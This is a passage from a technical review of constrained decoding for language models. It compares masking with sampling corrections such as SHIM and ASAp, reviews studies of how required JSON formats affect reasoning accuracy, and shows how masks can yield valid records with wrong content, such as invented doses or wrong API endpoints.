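All these methods repeat work for every new request. SHIM, by Özgü and colleagues, instead estimates c in advance. They collect 1,000 unmasked outputs for each grammar and label each by whether it parses. They then train a small statistical model to predict that label from the candidate token and the parser's current position, which a guided generation library already tracks. During generation, SHIM multiplies each permitted token's probability by this prediction.

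On 14 small grammars for bit-vector expressions, masking gave an average KL divergence of about 0.16. A logistic regression, which was the less compute-intensive of the two full models, reduced the average to about 0.04, but did worse than masking on two of the grammars. Masking was also the best method for one of four database queries.

| Method | Match with true conditioning | Measured cost | Measured by |
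|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Does not improve with more samples | 2.97 seconds per output | Özgü and colleagues |
| Rejection sampling | Exact | 250 attempts per valid SQLite file | Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues |
| ASAp | Exact only in the limit | 16.62 seconds per output; 84 minutes for one output with a full SQL grammar | Özgü and colleagues |
| MCMC | Closer with more steps | 2.4 to 20 times as slow as SHIM | Özgü and colleagues |
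| CARS | Exact | 3.4 to 4.2 times as long as SHIM to the first valid output | Özgü and colleagues |
| SHIM | Learned approximation | 2.52 seconds per output, after up to 5 minutes of training | Özgü and colleagues |

SHIM was slightly faster than masking, probably because it avoided some long completions that a poor early choice would have forced. The comparison is less fair to ASAp, which Özgü and colleagues stopped after 100 outputs per grammar because it was slow. They compared MCMC and CARS with SHIM only on how much computation they needed, so the table doesn't show which of the three gives the best distribution in a given amount of time.

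Every method in the table is designed to reproduce the model's own relative probabilities for valid outputs, which improves correctness only if those probabilities favor correct outputs. Park and colleagues found that ASAp produced more correct programs mainly where it had converged well, as one would expect if the model already assigned high probability to correct programs.

### Why a permitted right answer cannot become less likely

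Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking cannot reduce the probability of the right answer if the mask permits that answer and the prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer stay the same.

The proof follows from the rescaling at each step. Let P(y) be the unmasked model's probability for the complete right answer y, which consists of T tokens. Each step divides the next token's probability by Z, the total for the permitted tokens, so the masked probability of the whole answer is

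`q(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)`

Z, the total probability of the tokens the mask allows at a given step, is never greater than 1, so dividing by it either raises the probability of the right answer or leaves it unchanged. The probability rises if the mask removes a token with a probability above zero at any step in generating that answer.

The formula applies to every permitted answer, including the wrong ones. In the example with A and B, the mask removes nothing at the first step, so Z is 1. At the later steps, the product of the Z values is 0.1 for the A answer and 0.9 for the B answer. The probability of the A answer therefore rises from 0.06 to 0.60, a factor of ten, while the probability of the B answer rises from 0.36 to 0.40, a factor of about 1.1. Conditioning would have multiplied both by the same factor, about 2.4.

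If B leads to the right answer, masking raises accuracy from 36% to 40%, as the proof requires. Without a mask, though, 58 of every 100 outputs would have visible format errors, and 36 of the remaining 42 would be correct. A developer who retried after each format error would therefore get the right answer 86% of the time, in an average of 2.4 attempts. With the mask, all 100 records would parse and need no retries, but 60 would be wrong, because the mask turns most of the format errors into wrong records that look valid.

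In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula but treat it as evidence of harm. They call Z the feasible mass and point out that masking favours answers whose paths have low feasible mass. In one of their examples, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only a JSON record with the answer. The model was likely to begin with ordinary words such as "Ok", so the feasible mass was close to zero for the first tokens of the record. The masked model answered 27, although the correct answer is 14.

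The two papers are consistent. The unmasked model was very unlikely to write only a JSON record containing 14, so masking could make that record much more likely and still leave it less likely than the record containing 27. Reddy and colleagues address this by having the model write an unmasked draft first, then produce the masked record with the draft in its context. In the example, this raised the probability of 14 to close to 1. Nguyen and colleagues' proof does not cover this improvement, because the draft changes the model's input.

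### What the proof assumes

Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, even if it is a correct JSON record inside a Markdown code fence (a pair of markers that chat programs use to display code). They concede that this may seem harsh, but if the evaluation accepted fenced records and the mask did not, the mask would exclude some correct answers and the proof would no longer apply.

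Whether a mask improves measured accuracy can depend on how answers are scored. Suppose a model answers in prose 80% of the time and is always right when it does. It answers in JSON the other 20% of the time and is right in half of those cases. A mask that permits only JSON raises the share of responses that are correct JSON from 10% to 50%, which helps a program that can read only JSON. But for a person who can read either format, the mask lowers accuracy from 90% to 50%. Both measurements are legitimate. The effect can be large in practice. On school mathematics problems, Google's Gemma 2 model scored 0% on JSON answers without a mask and 86.7% with one, because almost none of its unmasked outputs parsed.

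The reasoning also has to stay fixed, because a mask applied while the model is still reasoning can make some lines of reasoning more likely and others less, just as it favoured A over B. A line of reasoning that usually leads to the right answer may lose more probability than the final answer gains. Nguyen and colleagues accept that overall accuracy can then rise or fall.

The prompt also matters, because adding a format instruction changes P itself before the mask is applied, and the proof does not bound that change.

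Most of their experiments used a temperature of 0, at which the model always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. The formula describes random sampling, but a similar guarantee holds at temperature 0. If the most probable tokens at each step spell out a right answer in a permitted format, the mask removes only other tokens, so the output stays the same.

The assumption most likely to fail unnoticed is that the mask permits the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues consider this easy to ensure, because a developer can enforce the layout and let the answer field contain any text. Even then, library errors can exclude the right answer, as with the engine that rejected valid SQL in Li and colleagues' tests. Developers also often restrict the answer field deliberately, which can help if every right answer meets the restriction but does harm otherwise. In one case where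 it helped, a model's reasoning listed the letters o, y, a and a, and a rule requiring four letters corrected its answer from "oya" to "oyaa".

### When the right answer is not permitted

For example, a program might extract doses from medical notes into a form with a required dose field that accepts only a number of milligrams. One note names a drug but gives no dose. The unmasked model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "not stated", 0.06 to 5 mg and 0.04 to 10 mg. For simplicity, this example treats each answer as a single token.

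The form has no value for "not stated", so the mask removes it. The remaining probabilities add up to 10%, and dividing each by that total gives 60% for 5 mg and 40% for 10 mg. Both doses are now ten times as likely as before, and the right answer, "not stated", has fallen from 90% to zero. At a temperature of 0, the program would record 5 mg every time, so running it again would seem to confirm the dose.

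Better sampling does not help. The choice takes only one step, and both doses complete the field equally well, so true conditioning also gives 60% and 40%. Rejection sampling, ASAp, CARS and the other corrections would all target the same wrong distribution, because they restore the model's relative probabilities among permitted answers, and its most probable answer is not permitted. A refusal is lost in the same way if the schema has no room for it.

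A program that reads only the finished record cannot determine whether the model copied the dose from the note or made it up. Suppose a second note does state a dose but is smudged, and the model assigns 0.60 to 5 mg and 0.40 to 10 mg. After masking, the output distribution is the same for both notes, and a validator passes both records, even though the model had assigned a 90% probability to the first note giving no dose and was uncertain only about which dose the second note gives.

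The lost information is in Z, which is 0.10 for the first note and 1 for the second. A server could calculate Z from the model's scores before applying the mask and report it with the record. A low value would be a useful but ambiguous warning, because Z is also low when the model would have given the correct dose in prose, such as "The dose is 5 mg".

The more direct remedy is to permit a null value, which marks a field as empty. If the model moves all of its 0.90 from "not stated" to null, the program records null 90% of the time. But the mask only compares strings, so it still blocks "not stated" even though that means the same as null. If the model gave 0.85 to "not stated" and only 0.05 to null, the permitted answers would total 0.15, and the program would record null 33% of the time, 5 mg 40% and 10 mg 27%.

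Models can still express some of their judgement when a mask blocks their preferred wording. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative" but permitted only alternatives such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy, which had been between 82% and 95%, fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. Those alternatives still expressed the right answer, whereas a form without a null value gives the model no way to record that a dose is missing. A developer who adds null should also explain in the prompt when to use it, so that the model assigns its probability to null rather than to wording the mask blocks.

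## Whether a required format makes reasoning less accurate

Language models solve hard problems more reliably when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. These steps become part of the input the model uses to produce the answer. Nguyen and colleagues proved that a mask cannot lower the probability of a correct answer that it permits, but their proof assumes the steps are fixed. A required format can shorten the steps or move them after the answer. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about how much this reduces accuracy and whether the mask or the format instruction in the prompt is the cause.

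### The experiment that started the dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three reasoning tasks. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. In Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of several names, and in Shuffled Objects it tracks objects through a series of swaps. The models answered in prose, in a format that the prompt requested, in prose that a second step converted into the format, or in JSON mode, an API setting that guarantees valid JSON but no particular schema. Because small changes in wording can affect a model's score, Tam and colleagues averaged the results over nine prompts. A separate model extracted the final answers.

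Accuracy on these tasks usually fell as the restrictions tightened. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76% of the GSM8K problems when answering in prose and 75% when the prompt asked for JSON in any layout, but only 49% when the prompt also specified one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 75% to 65% and then to 49%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's stayed at about 89% in all three settings. None of them used a mask, so the drop came from the prompt alone.

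Format errors may account for some of the lost accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 87% to 23% with the schema in the prompt, but about 60% of its JSON outputs on GSM8K did not parse. GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON almost always parsed, so its 27-point loss came from wrong answers.

JSON mode did particularly badly on Last Letter. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo had put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every JSON-mode response, so the stated reason could not affect the answer. JSON mode accepts fields in any order, so the mask allowed this order but did not require it.

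A schema that fixes the order of the fields should avoid the problem. When OpenAI began to enforce full schemas, Tam and colleagues repeated the reasoning tasks with GPT-4o-mini:

| Task | Prose | Format requested in the prompt | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Shuffled Objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Last Letter | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

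The enforced schema is the strictest of the four settings, yet it beat both JSON mode and the format instruction on every task. This fits poorly with the paper's general conclusion that stricter constraints do more harm. Changing the prompt often affected scores more than changing the setting did, so the ranking of the settings matters more than the exact gaps between them.

Tam and colleagues also tested classification, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses for a patient or one of five categories for a financial text. On these tasks, JSON mode did about as well as prose and sometimes better, and it greatly improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's results on the diagnoses. They suggest that a structured answer reduces errors in selecting an option. Classification also needs fewer written reasoning steps that a format could disrupt.

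In the same year, dottxt, the company behind Outlines, objected in a reply called *Say What You Mean* that the comparison was unfair because the prompts and the methods of extracting answers were not equivalent for prose and structured output. The company has a commercial interest in showing that masks do no harm. Still, the objection is reasonable given the original paper's evidence, since a reversed pair of fields and many unparseable records both produced gaps that look like failures of reasoning.

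### Separating the prompt from the mask

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) kept the prompt fixed while switching the mask on and off in six open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and the formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. If an output did not parse, they searched it for the answer by other means, so a format error alone did not count as a wrong answer.

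Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. The effect was statistically significant in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format. In 36 of those, it was already present with the prompt alone, and the other three showed it only with the mask. Most of the loss remained when examples or a description of the schema were added to the prompt. Lee and colleagues conclude that improving the decoder, as the sampling corrections from Park and colleagues and others aim to do, cannot recover most of the lost accuracy.

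Ratings of writing also fell when Lee and colleagues asked for essays and similar texts in LaTeX. A judge model rated Qwen3-8B's LaTeX texts 13.7 points lower than its plain prose, which scored 51.5. Removing the LaTeX markup before judging hardly changed the ratings, so the drop was probably due to worse writing and not to the markup.

Nguyen and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about the prompt, but found that the mask helps. They tested eleven open models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, with the models' built-in thinking modes turned off. They masked output with Litelines, which co-author Silva publishes, and compared it with unmasked output under the same prompt. They distinguished three kinds of constraint. A format constraint enforces the layout but allows any text as the answer. A validity constraint adds known facts about the answer, such as that it has four letters.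 A reasoning constraint specifies part of the reasoning.

The models reasoned inside the JSON record, in prose before a short JSON record, or in prose that a second model converted to JSON. The table gives results on Last Letter for three of the models.

| Model | Where it reasons | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Inside the JSON | 0% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
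| Llama 3 8B | In prose first | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Inside the JSON | 23.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | In prose first | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Inside the JSON | 90.4% | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | In prose first | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

A format constraint helps greatly when the model gets the answer right but writes it in a form that the scorer rejects, as Qwen3.5-9B did inside JSON. When the output already parsed, the constraint added little or nothing.

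The validity constraint gave more consistent gains, up to 17.4 points for Llama 3 8B. Part of this gain came from the developer working out the length of the answer and putting it in the schema. A program that rejected answers of the wrong length and asked again might correct some of the same errors, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test one.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a reasoning constraint that forced the output to begin with "Let's think step by step". It generally improved accuracy on GSM8K and on problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on the AIME problems by 6.6 points. They consider such constraints hard to use in practice because a developer would have to know in advance which line of reasoning suits the problem.

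The largest difference in the table is between the two rows for Llama 3 8B. With the same type of mask, the model scored 2% when it reasoned inside the JSON and 71% when it reasoned in prose first. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gaps to the prompt, but the two conditions differ in both the prompt's wording and where the model may reason, so the experiment does not show which matters.

### Why one experiment blamed the mask

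Reddy and colleagues also separated the effect of the prompt from that of the mask, and came to the opposite conclusion. They tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Describing the JSON schema in the prompt lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points. Turning on the mask lowered it by a further 9 to 28 points.

Much of the conflict with Nguyen and colleagues comes from how answers were scored. Reddy and colleagues measured this effect by checking whether the answer was right, regardless of its format. The same paper also reports how often models with a format instruction but no mask gave a right answer in valid JSON. The table shows both measures.

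| Model size | No mask, right in any form | No mask, right and in valid JSON | With mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| 1.5B | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 3B | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| 7B | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| 8B | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| 14B | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

The mask barely changes accuracy or raises it slightly if only answers in valid JSON count, but it lowers accuracy considerably if correct answers count in any format. The two unmasked columns come from separate experiments whose prompts may have differed somewhat, but the pattern holds for all six models.

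The disagreement with Lee and colleagues comes partly from averaging. Their figure of 1.6 points covers every task and format, but the mask lowered scores more in the one combination that Reddy and colleagues tested, mathematics in JSON. There, the prompt alone lowered the six open models' scores by an average of about 7 points, and the prompt with the mask lowered them by about 11. SmolLM3, the smallest model, lost 12 points with the prompt alone and 23 with the mask added. Scoring cannot explain the disagreement, because Lee and colleagues also accepted right answers in the wrong form.

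The two papers' results still differ, possibly because accuracy falls whenever a model reasons inside the format, whether the prompt or a mask makes it do so. A model that follows the format instruction would then lose accuracy as soon as the prompt changes, while one that ignores the instruction and reasons in ordinary prose would lose accuracy only when a mask forces it to comply. The older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models that Reddy and colleagues used often failed to produce valid JSON when prompted for it, which fits this explanation. But an invalid record may also contain reasoning in the requested layout with a small error, such as an unescaped backslash from a mathematical formula. Testing the explanation directly would require recording where each unmasked model did its reasoning, which neither paper reports.

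Studies also disagree on whether constraints help. Nguyen and colleagues found that validity constraints almost always do, but Reddy and colleagues found that a stricter answer field lowered accuracy. When they required an integer instead of text on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 3.4 points and Qwen2.5-3B fell from 81.6% to 63.0%. The drop for the 3B model may be overstated, because their main results give it 73.2% with the text field. Even a 10-point loss would be surprising, though, because the answers to these problems are whole numbers.

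### How much room the format leaves for reasoning

The same schema can greatly reduce one model's accuracy and leave another's unchanged, and neither the prompt nor the mask explains why. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) argues that the outcome depends on the model's spare capacity. On this view, a model that writes JSON has to keep track of brackets, quotation marks and required fields while it solves the problem. This does no harm if the problem is easy for the model, but it crowds out reasoning steps if the problem is near the limit of what the model can do.

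Fan tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with format instructions and API settings, but did not enforce a schema at the token level. On GSM8K, which is easy for all four models, no format made a statistically significant difference. Fan then took 100 problems from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark and used a 1,774-character schema with fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. As a control, Fan asked for the same content in prose.

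| Model | Short prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The control shows that a long list of demands costs some accuracy even in prose, and that JSON costs Haiku and GPT-4o-mini considerably more.

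However, most of Haiku's loss occurred because Fan had limited outputs to 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49% of Haiku's JSON answers. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its accuracy rose to 84.0%, less than 5 points below its score in prose. GPT-4o-mini never reached the original limit, and a higher one raised its score only from 34% to 36%. GPT-4o-mini's result is therefore better evidence than Haiku's that formatting competes with reasoning, although Fan had no access to the model's internals and could not observe this competition directly.

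Accuracy was also lower with larger schemas. With one field for reasoning and one for the answer, Haiku scored 90.3% and GPT-4o-mini 58.3%, about the same as in prose or better. With the full schema, they scored 55.3% and 36.3% in that series of runs. The longer schemas had more text, more fields and deeper nesting, any of which could have caused the drop.

This also explains why Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in Fan's main experiment but none in tests by Lee and colleagues. Fan's results with the short schema agree with theirs.

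The result for Sonnet is less certain than it looks in the table. When Fan later repeated the test with the full schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of about 90%, while its scores under the other conditions in that series stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic's servers ran the model. That may be right, but the drop occurred only with the long schema and is about as large as the loss Fan reports for weaker models. The claim that strong models can follow a complicated format without losing accuracy needs independent replication.

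### Forced function calls

Fan also compared the ways in which a developer can get a record out of GPT-4o-mini, using the same hard problems.

| Setting | Accuracy | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 60% | 752 |
| API JSON mode | 51% | 436 |
| Long schema in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

The difference between prose and JSON mode could be due to chance, since Fan tested only 100 problems. The other two losses are too large to be due to chance.

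When GPT-4o-mini was forced to answer with a tool call, it wrote only the function's arguments, so it could not work through the problem in writing first. Many of these problems need several calculations that depend on earlier ones, and a model that cannot write down the intermediate results has to guess most of the answers.

When Fan let the models decide whether to call the function, the loss in accuracy disappeared. GPT-4o-mini called it in only 8 of 100 cases and scored 57%. GPT-4o also scored 57%, and in 70 of 100 cases it both wrote out its reasoning and called the function. Anthropic's API lets Claude write text before a tool call, and Haiku scored 88% in that mode.

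A schema with only an answer field can similarly reduce accuracy, even without a forced call. When Fan prompted GPT-4o to use such a schema, its accuracy fell to 17%. Adding a reasoning field brought it back to 58.7%.

### Field names act as instructions

Field names can also change what a model writes in the fields, because the model generates each name as part of the text and computes the field's content from it. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) tested this by replacing the field name "steps" with "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". The rest of the record stayed the same, and XGrammar enforced the schema in every run.

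Le changed the name in the mask, the prompt's schema, or both. The table gives the accuracy of four of the seven open models.

| Model and task | "steps" in both | Long name in the mask only | Long name in the prompt only | Long name in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 81.3% | 89.1% | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 60.5% | 48.5% | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, MATH500 | 38.4% | 34.2% | 36.8% | 34.6% |
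| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 41.8% | 24.0% | 43.0% | 47.4% |

The two largest accuracy losses, for the Llama and DeepSeek models, occurred when the mask forced a field name that differed from the one in the prompt. Both became gains when the names matched. A likely reason is that a mismatch makes the model continue from a field name its instructions did not mention, though Le did not test this explanation separately.

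When the names matched, the long version beat "steps" for six of the seven models on each task. On MATH500, many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The schema in the prompt should therefore agree with the schema in the mask. The results also make the earlier comparisons harder to interpret, because researchers who used different field names were in effect giving different instructions.

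### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to put a reasoning field before the answer field and enforce that order. This would have prevented GPT-3.5 Turbo from putting the answer before the reasoning in JSON mode, and it explains GPT-4o's recovery from 17% to 58.7%. It is not enough for some models, such as Llama 3 8B, which had a reasoning field in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues but still scored only 2% on Last Letter.

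Letting the model reason in prose and applying the format afterwards is more reliable. Fan told the models to think first and then write the JSON, all in one response. Haiku regained about 80% of the accuracy it had lost when reasoning and formatting at the same time, and GPT-4o-mini regained 87%. GPT-4o scored higher than it had in plain prose (58.3% against 53.0%), possibly because the two-phase prompt was also more detailed than the prose prompt.

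Nguyen and colleagues implemented the same idea with a mask that stays off until the model signals that it has finished reasoning. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 71.8% when the mask made it reason inside JSON and 77.8% when the mask applied only to the answer. It scored 77.1% when it reasoned in prose and a second model converted the prose to JSON. The delayed mask added fewer than 15 tokens to each output, while the second model nearly doubled the number of tokens.

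According to Nguyen and colleagues, Banerjee and colleagues proved that a grammar with a finite set of outputs and no place for reasoning reduces the range of problems a model can solve. CRANE, a method that Banerjee's group published in 2025, therefore adds rules to a restrictive grammar that permit free text before the constrained answer, so the model can alternate between the two. Reddy and colleagues point out that if the format has to start with the first token, as in the arguments of a tool call, no free text is possible and CRANE works like an ordinary mask.

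The paper's own method, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, avoids this by generating the unmasked draft and the masked record in separate calls, so the final output contains only the record. Average accuracy across six models and four problem sets rose from 32.9% with an ordinary mask to 43.5% with this method. On GSM8K, the gain was largest for small models. The 1B model went from 15.2% to 39.0% and the 1.5B model from 49.4% to 73.9%, while the 14B model went from 86.4% to 95.2%.

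The second call added less than half a minute to the time needed for the 500 MATH500 problems. For a 7B model, the time on one GPU rose from 1.57 to 1.78 minutes. For a 1B model, it rose from 1.0 to 1.36 minutes.

Some of the improvement came from letting the model generate more text. When Reddy and colleagues gave both methods the same total number of tokens on MATH500, the gain for the 1.5B model shrank from 23 points to about 3, and for the 8B model from about 6 to about 4. The 1B model still improved from 6.4% to 15.8%.

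The draft also limits the method's accuracy. The second call corrected wrong drafts at most 3.3% of the time, and it introduced errors into between 16% and 27% of the correct drafts, even though it only had to copy the answer into a record. The 7B model, for example, solved 71.4% of the MATH500 problems in its drafts but only 52.8% in the final records. A developer who uses this method should compare the record with the draft, especially when the answer contains mathematical notation.

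Another possible remedy is to let the model check its own work, but this can fail if the check also has to follow a format. Fan cites a problem that Zhou (2026) calls "structure snowballing", in which a model that reviews its output under format constraints focuses on the format at the expense of the reasoning. This suggests that self-correction, like the original solution, should be done in free text.

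### Newer and larger models

Most of these results come from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, which had to reason within the visible output. Many newer models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long hidden text before the answer. If the format applies only to the answer, it doesn't restrict the reasoning in the hidden text.

In tests by Lee and colleagues, asking for a format in the prompt raised the average accuracy of three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, by 1 to 3 points, even with thinking off. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5 points. With JSON enforcement on, none of the three newer models lost more than 2 points on any task. Their developers may have trained them to reason well in JSON, but do not publish enough detail to confirm this. With XML enforcement, however, GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on mathematics, which Lee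 and colleagues treat as a fault specific to that model.

Fan expects accuracy losses to reappear when problems are hard enough, and tested this on Claude Opus 4.7 with 133 AIME problems. Its accuracy fell from 96.2% in prose to 91.0% in JSON. On difficult science questions, it fell by 4 points. Neither result is statistically significant alone, and Fan decided to pool them only after seeing the data, so they are weak evidence for a small effect. With extended thinking on, Opus scored 94.7% in JSON on the AIME problems.

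Lee and colleagues report that thinking also restored most of the accuracy the open models had lost on reasoning tasks, but it did not help with writing. A request for LaTeX lowered the rated quality of Qwen3-32B's writing by 6.8 points without thinking and by 8.4 points with it. This makes sense if thinking helps by letting the model solve a problem before it has to use the format, since the model still has to compose prose in the format itself.

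Reddy and colleagues report the least favourable result for letting a model think before it gives a constrained answer. They let a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 think freely and applied a mask only to the answer. It scored 51.2% on MATH500, compared with 63.2% when the answer was unconstrained. When a second small model turned the reasoning into a record, the score was 62.6%. The reasoning model is very small, and it may have had more trouble with the JSON than with the mathematics.

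The experiments give little reason to expect a current reasoning model to lose as much accuracy as the small open models did, if it thinks first and then fills in a short schema. The effects of long schemas, low token limits and forced function calls are less certain. Fan tested forced calls only on GPT-4o-mini, so it is unknown whether a newer model with thinking turned off would lose as much accuracy.

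## Valid output with wrong content

Even when a format does not reduce a model's reasoning ability, the model can still fill a valid record with wrong content. Suppose a program reads receipts. Its schema requires a numeric price, a currency (USD or EUR), and a date, and it allows a tip. The model can pass the record to only one function, `save_receipt`. A mask prevents only some of the errors the model could make.

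| Error | Example | Does a mask prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required field | The record has no price | Yes |
| Wrong type | The price is the text "$4.98", not the number 4.98 | Yes |
| Value outside the list | The currency is "dollars" | Yes |
| Nonexistent function | The model calls `store_receipt` | Yes |
| False value | The price is 4.89, but the receipt shows 4.98 | No |
| Wrong choice from the list | The currency is EUR, but the customer paid in dollars | No |
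| Missing optional field | The receipt includes a tip, but the record does not | No |
| Invented entry | The receipt has no date, but the record does | No, and a required field can cause it |

When a mask blocks an error, the model has to write something else that the schema permits. This corrects the error if the model was about to put the right price in quotation marks, because it has to write the price as a number instead. But if the model was about to call a function that does not exist, it has to call a real one, which may be the wrong function.

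### Right values in the wrong form

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured validity and content separately in five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The 14 tasks included generating JSON records, following a given schema, calling functions, and extracting data from a business card, a receipt and a log. Each model did every task without a mask, with Outlines and with XGrammar, all at temperature 0. To score extracted data, Chavan compared each field with the expected answer, ignoring differences in case, spacing and punctuation. A stricter comparison had produced ten false alarms, such as "TechCorp Inc" without its final full stop.

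Both libraries raised validity to 100% for every model. The table gives the results for XGrammar.

| Model | Valid, no mask | Valid, with mask | Content, no mask | Content, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% | 92.9% | 100% |
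| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Content accuracy rose by almost exactly as much as validity for every model, so the mask seems to have fixed the invalid records without improving the content of the others. On the receipt, for example, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini wrote prices as text and scored zero for content, even where the digits were right. With the mask, they wrote the same prices as numbers and scored 100%.

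Chavan concludes that a content gap remains and depends on model size. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, has the largest gap, but all 5.7 points come from a single task. In that task, the user asked for a web search and an email, and the model called only the search function, with or without a mask. The schema required at least one call, so one call was valid. A schema that required two calls would have forced the model to add another call, though not necessarily the email.

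Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under XGrammar and received full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan calls this a "hollow rescue". The scorer checked only that the email had a body. Under Outlines the same model scored 92.9%, which is lower than its XGrammar score by about as much as one failed function-calling task would account for. Some of XGrammar's apparent advantage may therefore come from the marks it received for this email.

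The study is too small to establish how the gap changes with model size, with only 14 tasks and one scored output for each. Only the extraction and function-calling tasks had expected answers, and the averages appear to cover all 14 tasks, so the content scores are probably too high. Still, a masked 1B model scored far higher than an unmasked 3B model (98.6% against 77.7%), so a developer whose errors are mostly wrong types may not need the larger model.

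### Real functions that do the wrong thing

A nonexistent function is harder to correct than a misplaced quotation mark, because the model may not know which real function it needs. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, tested this on web APIs, which let programs use online services. A call must name an endpoint (a web address plus a request type) and supply the right arguments. Most web APIs publish a machine-readable specification that lists every endpoint and its arguments.

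Maninger and colleagues translated these specifications into regular expressions. Once the model has written the request type, the mask permits only addresses that accept that type. After the address, the mask permits only that endpoint's arguments, with values of the right type, and the model cannot end the call until it has supplied every required argument.

The main test had 395 tasks, one for each endpoint of Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. A typical task was to save a project as a template under a new name and make it public to its team. Maninger and colleagues ran each model's JavaScript in a closed environment and compared the resulting request with the correct one. The table averages results over the 16 open models that they tested in both settings and that could write runnable code without a mask.

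| Outcome | No mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| Code does not run | 8% | 19% |
| Endpoint does not exist | 31% | 0% |
| Endpoint exists but is wrong for the task | 22% | 36% |
| Right endpoint, wrong arguments | 26% | 13% |
| Correct call | 12% | 32% |

The mask eliminated calls to nonexistent endpoints, but the share of calls to the right endpoint rose only from 38% to 45%. The share of calls to real but wrong endpoints rose by 14 percentage points. In many cases where the model would have invented an endpoint, it appears to have chosen a wrong one from the list instead. A call to a nonexistent endpoint returns an error, but a call to the wrong endpoint may succeed and change something the user did not ask to change.

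Most of the gain came from the arguments. Among calls to the right endpoint, the mask raised the share that were fully correct from about a third to about 70%. In a second version of the test, the prompt contained the right endpoint, so the model only had to fill in the arguments. There, the mask raised average accuracy from 26% to 57% and cut the share of calls with an argument the API does not accept from 39% to zero.

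The remaining calls had missing arguments or wrong values. An argument can be optional in the API and still be necessary for the task. For example, a request to create a calendar event is valid without a reminder, even if the user asked for one. The mask also enforced only the type of each value, not narrower limits such as a numeric range or the format of an email address. Google Calendar's specification gives one such limit, a maximum page size of 250, only in the argument's prose description, which a program that converts schemas into masks cannot use.

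More code failed to run because some outputs were incomplete, some caused errors when they ran, and the search for a permitted token sometimes took too long. Maninger and colleagues suggest that the mask may be responsible because it distorts the model's probabilities. Their mask also permitted only one way of writing the call, although JavaScript programmers use others, so a model that assigns a higher probability to another style has to produce a less likely one.

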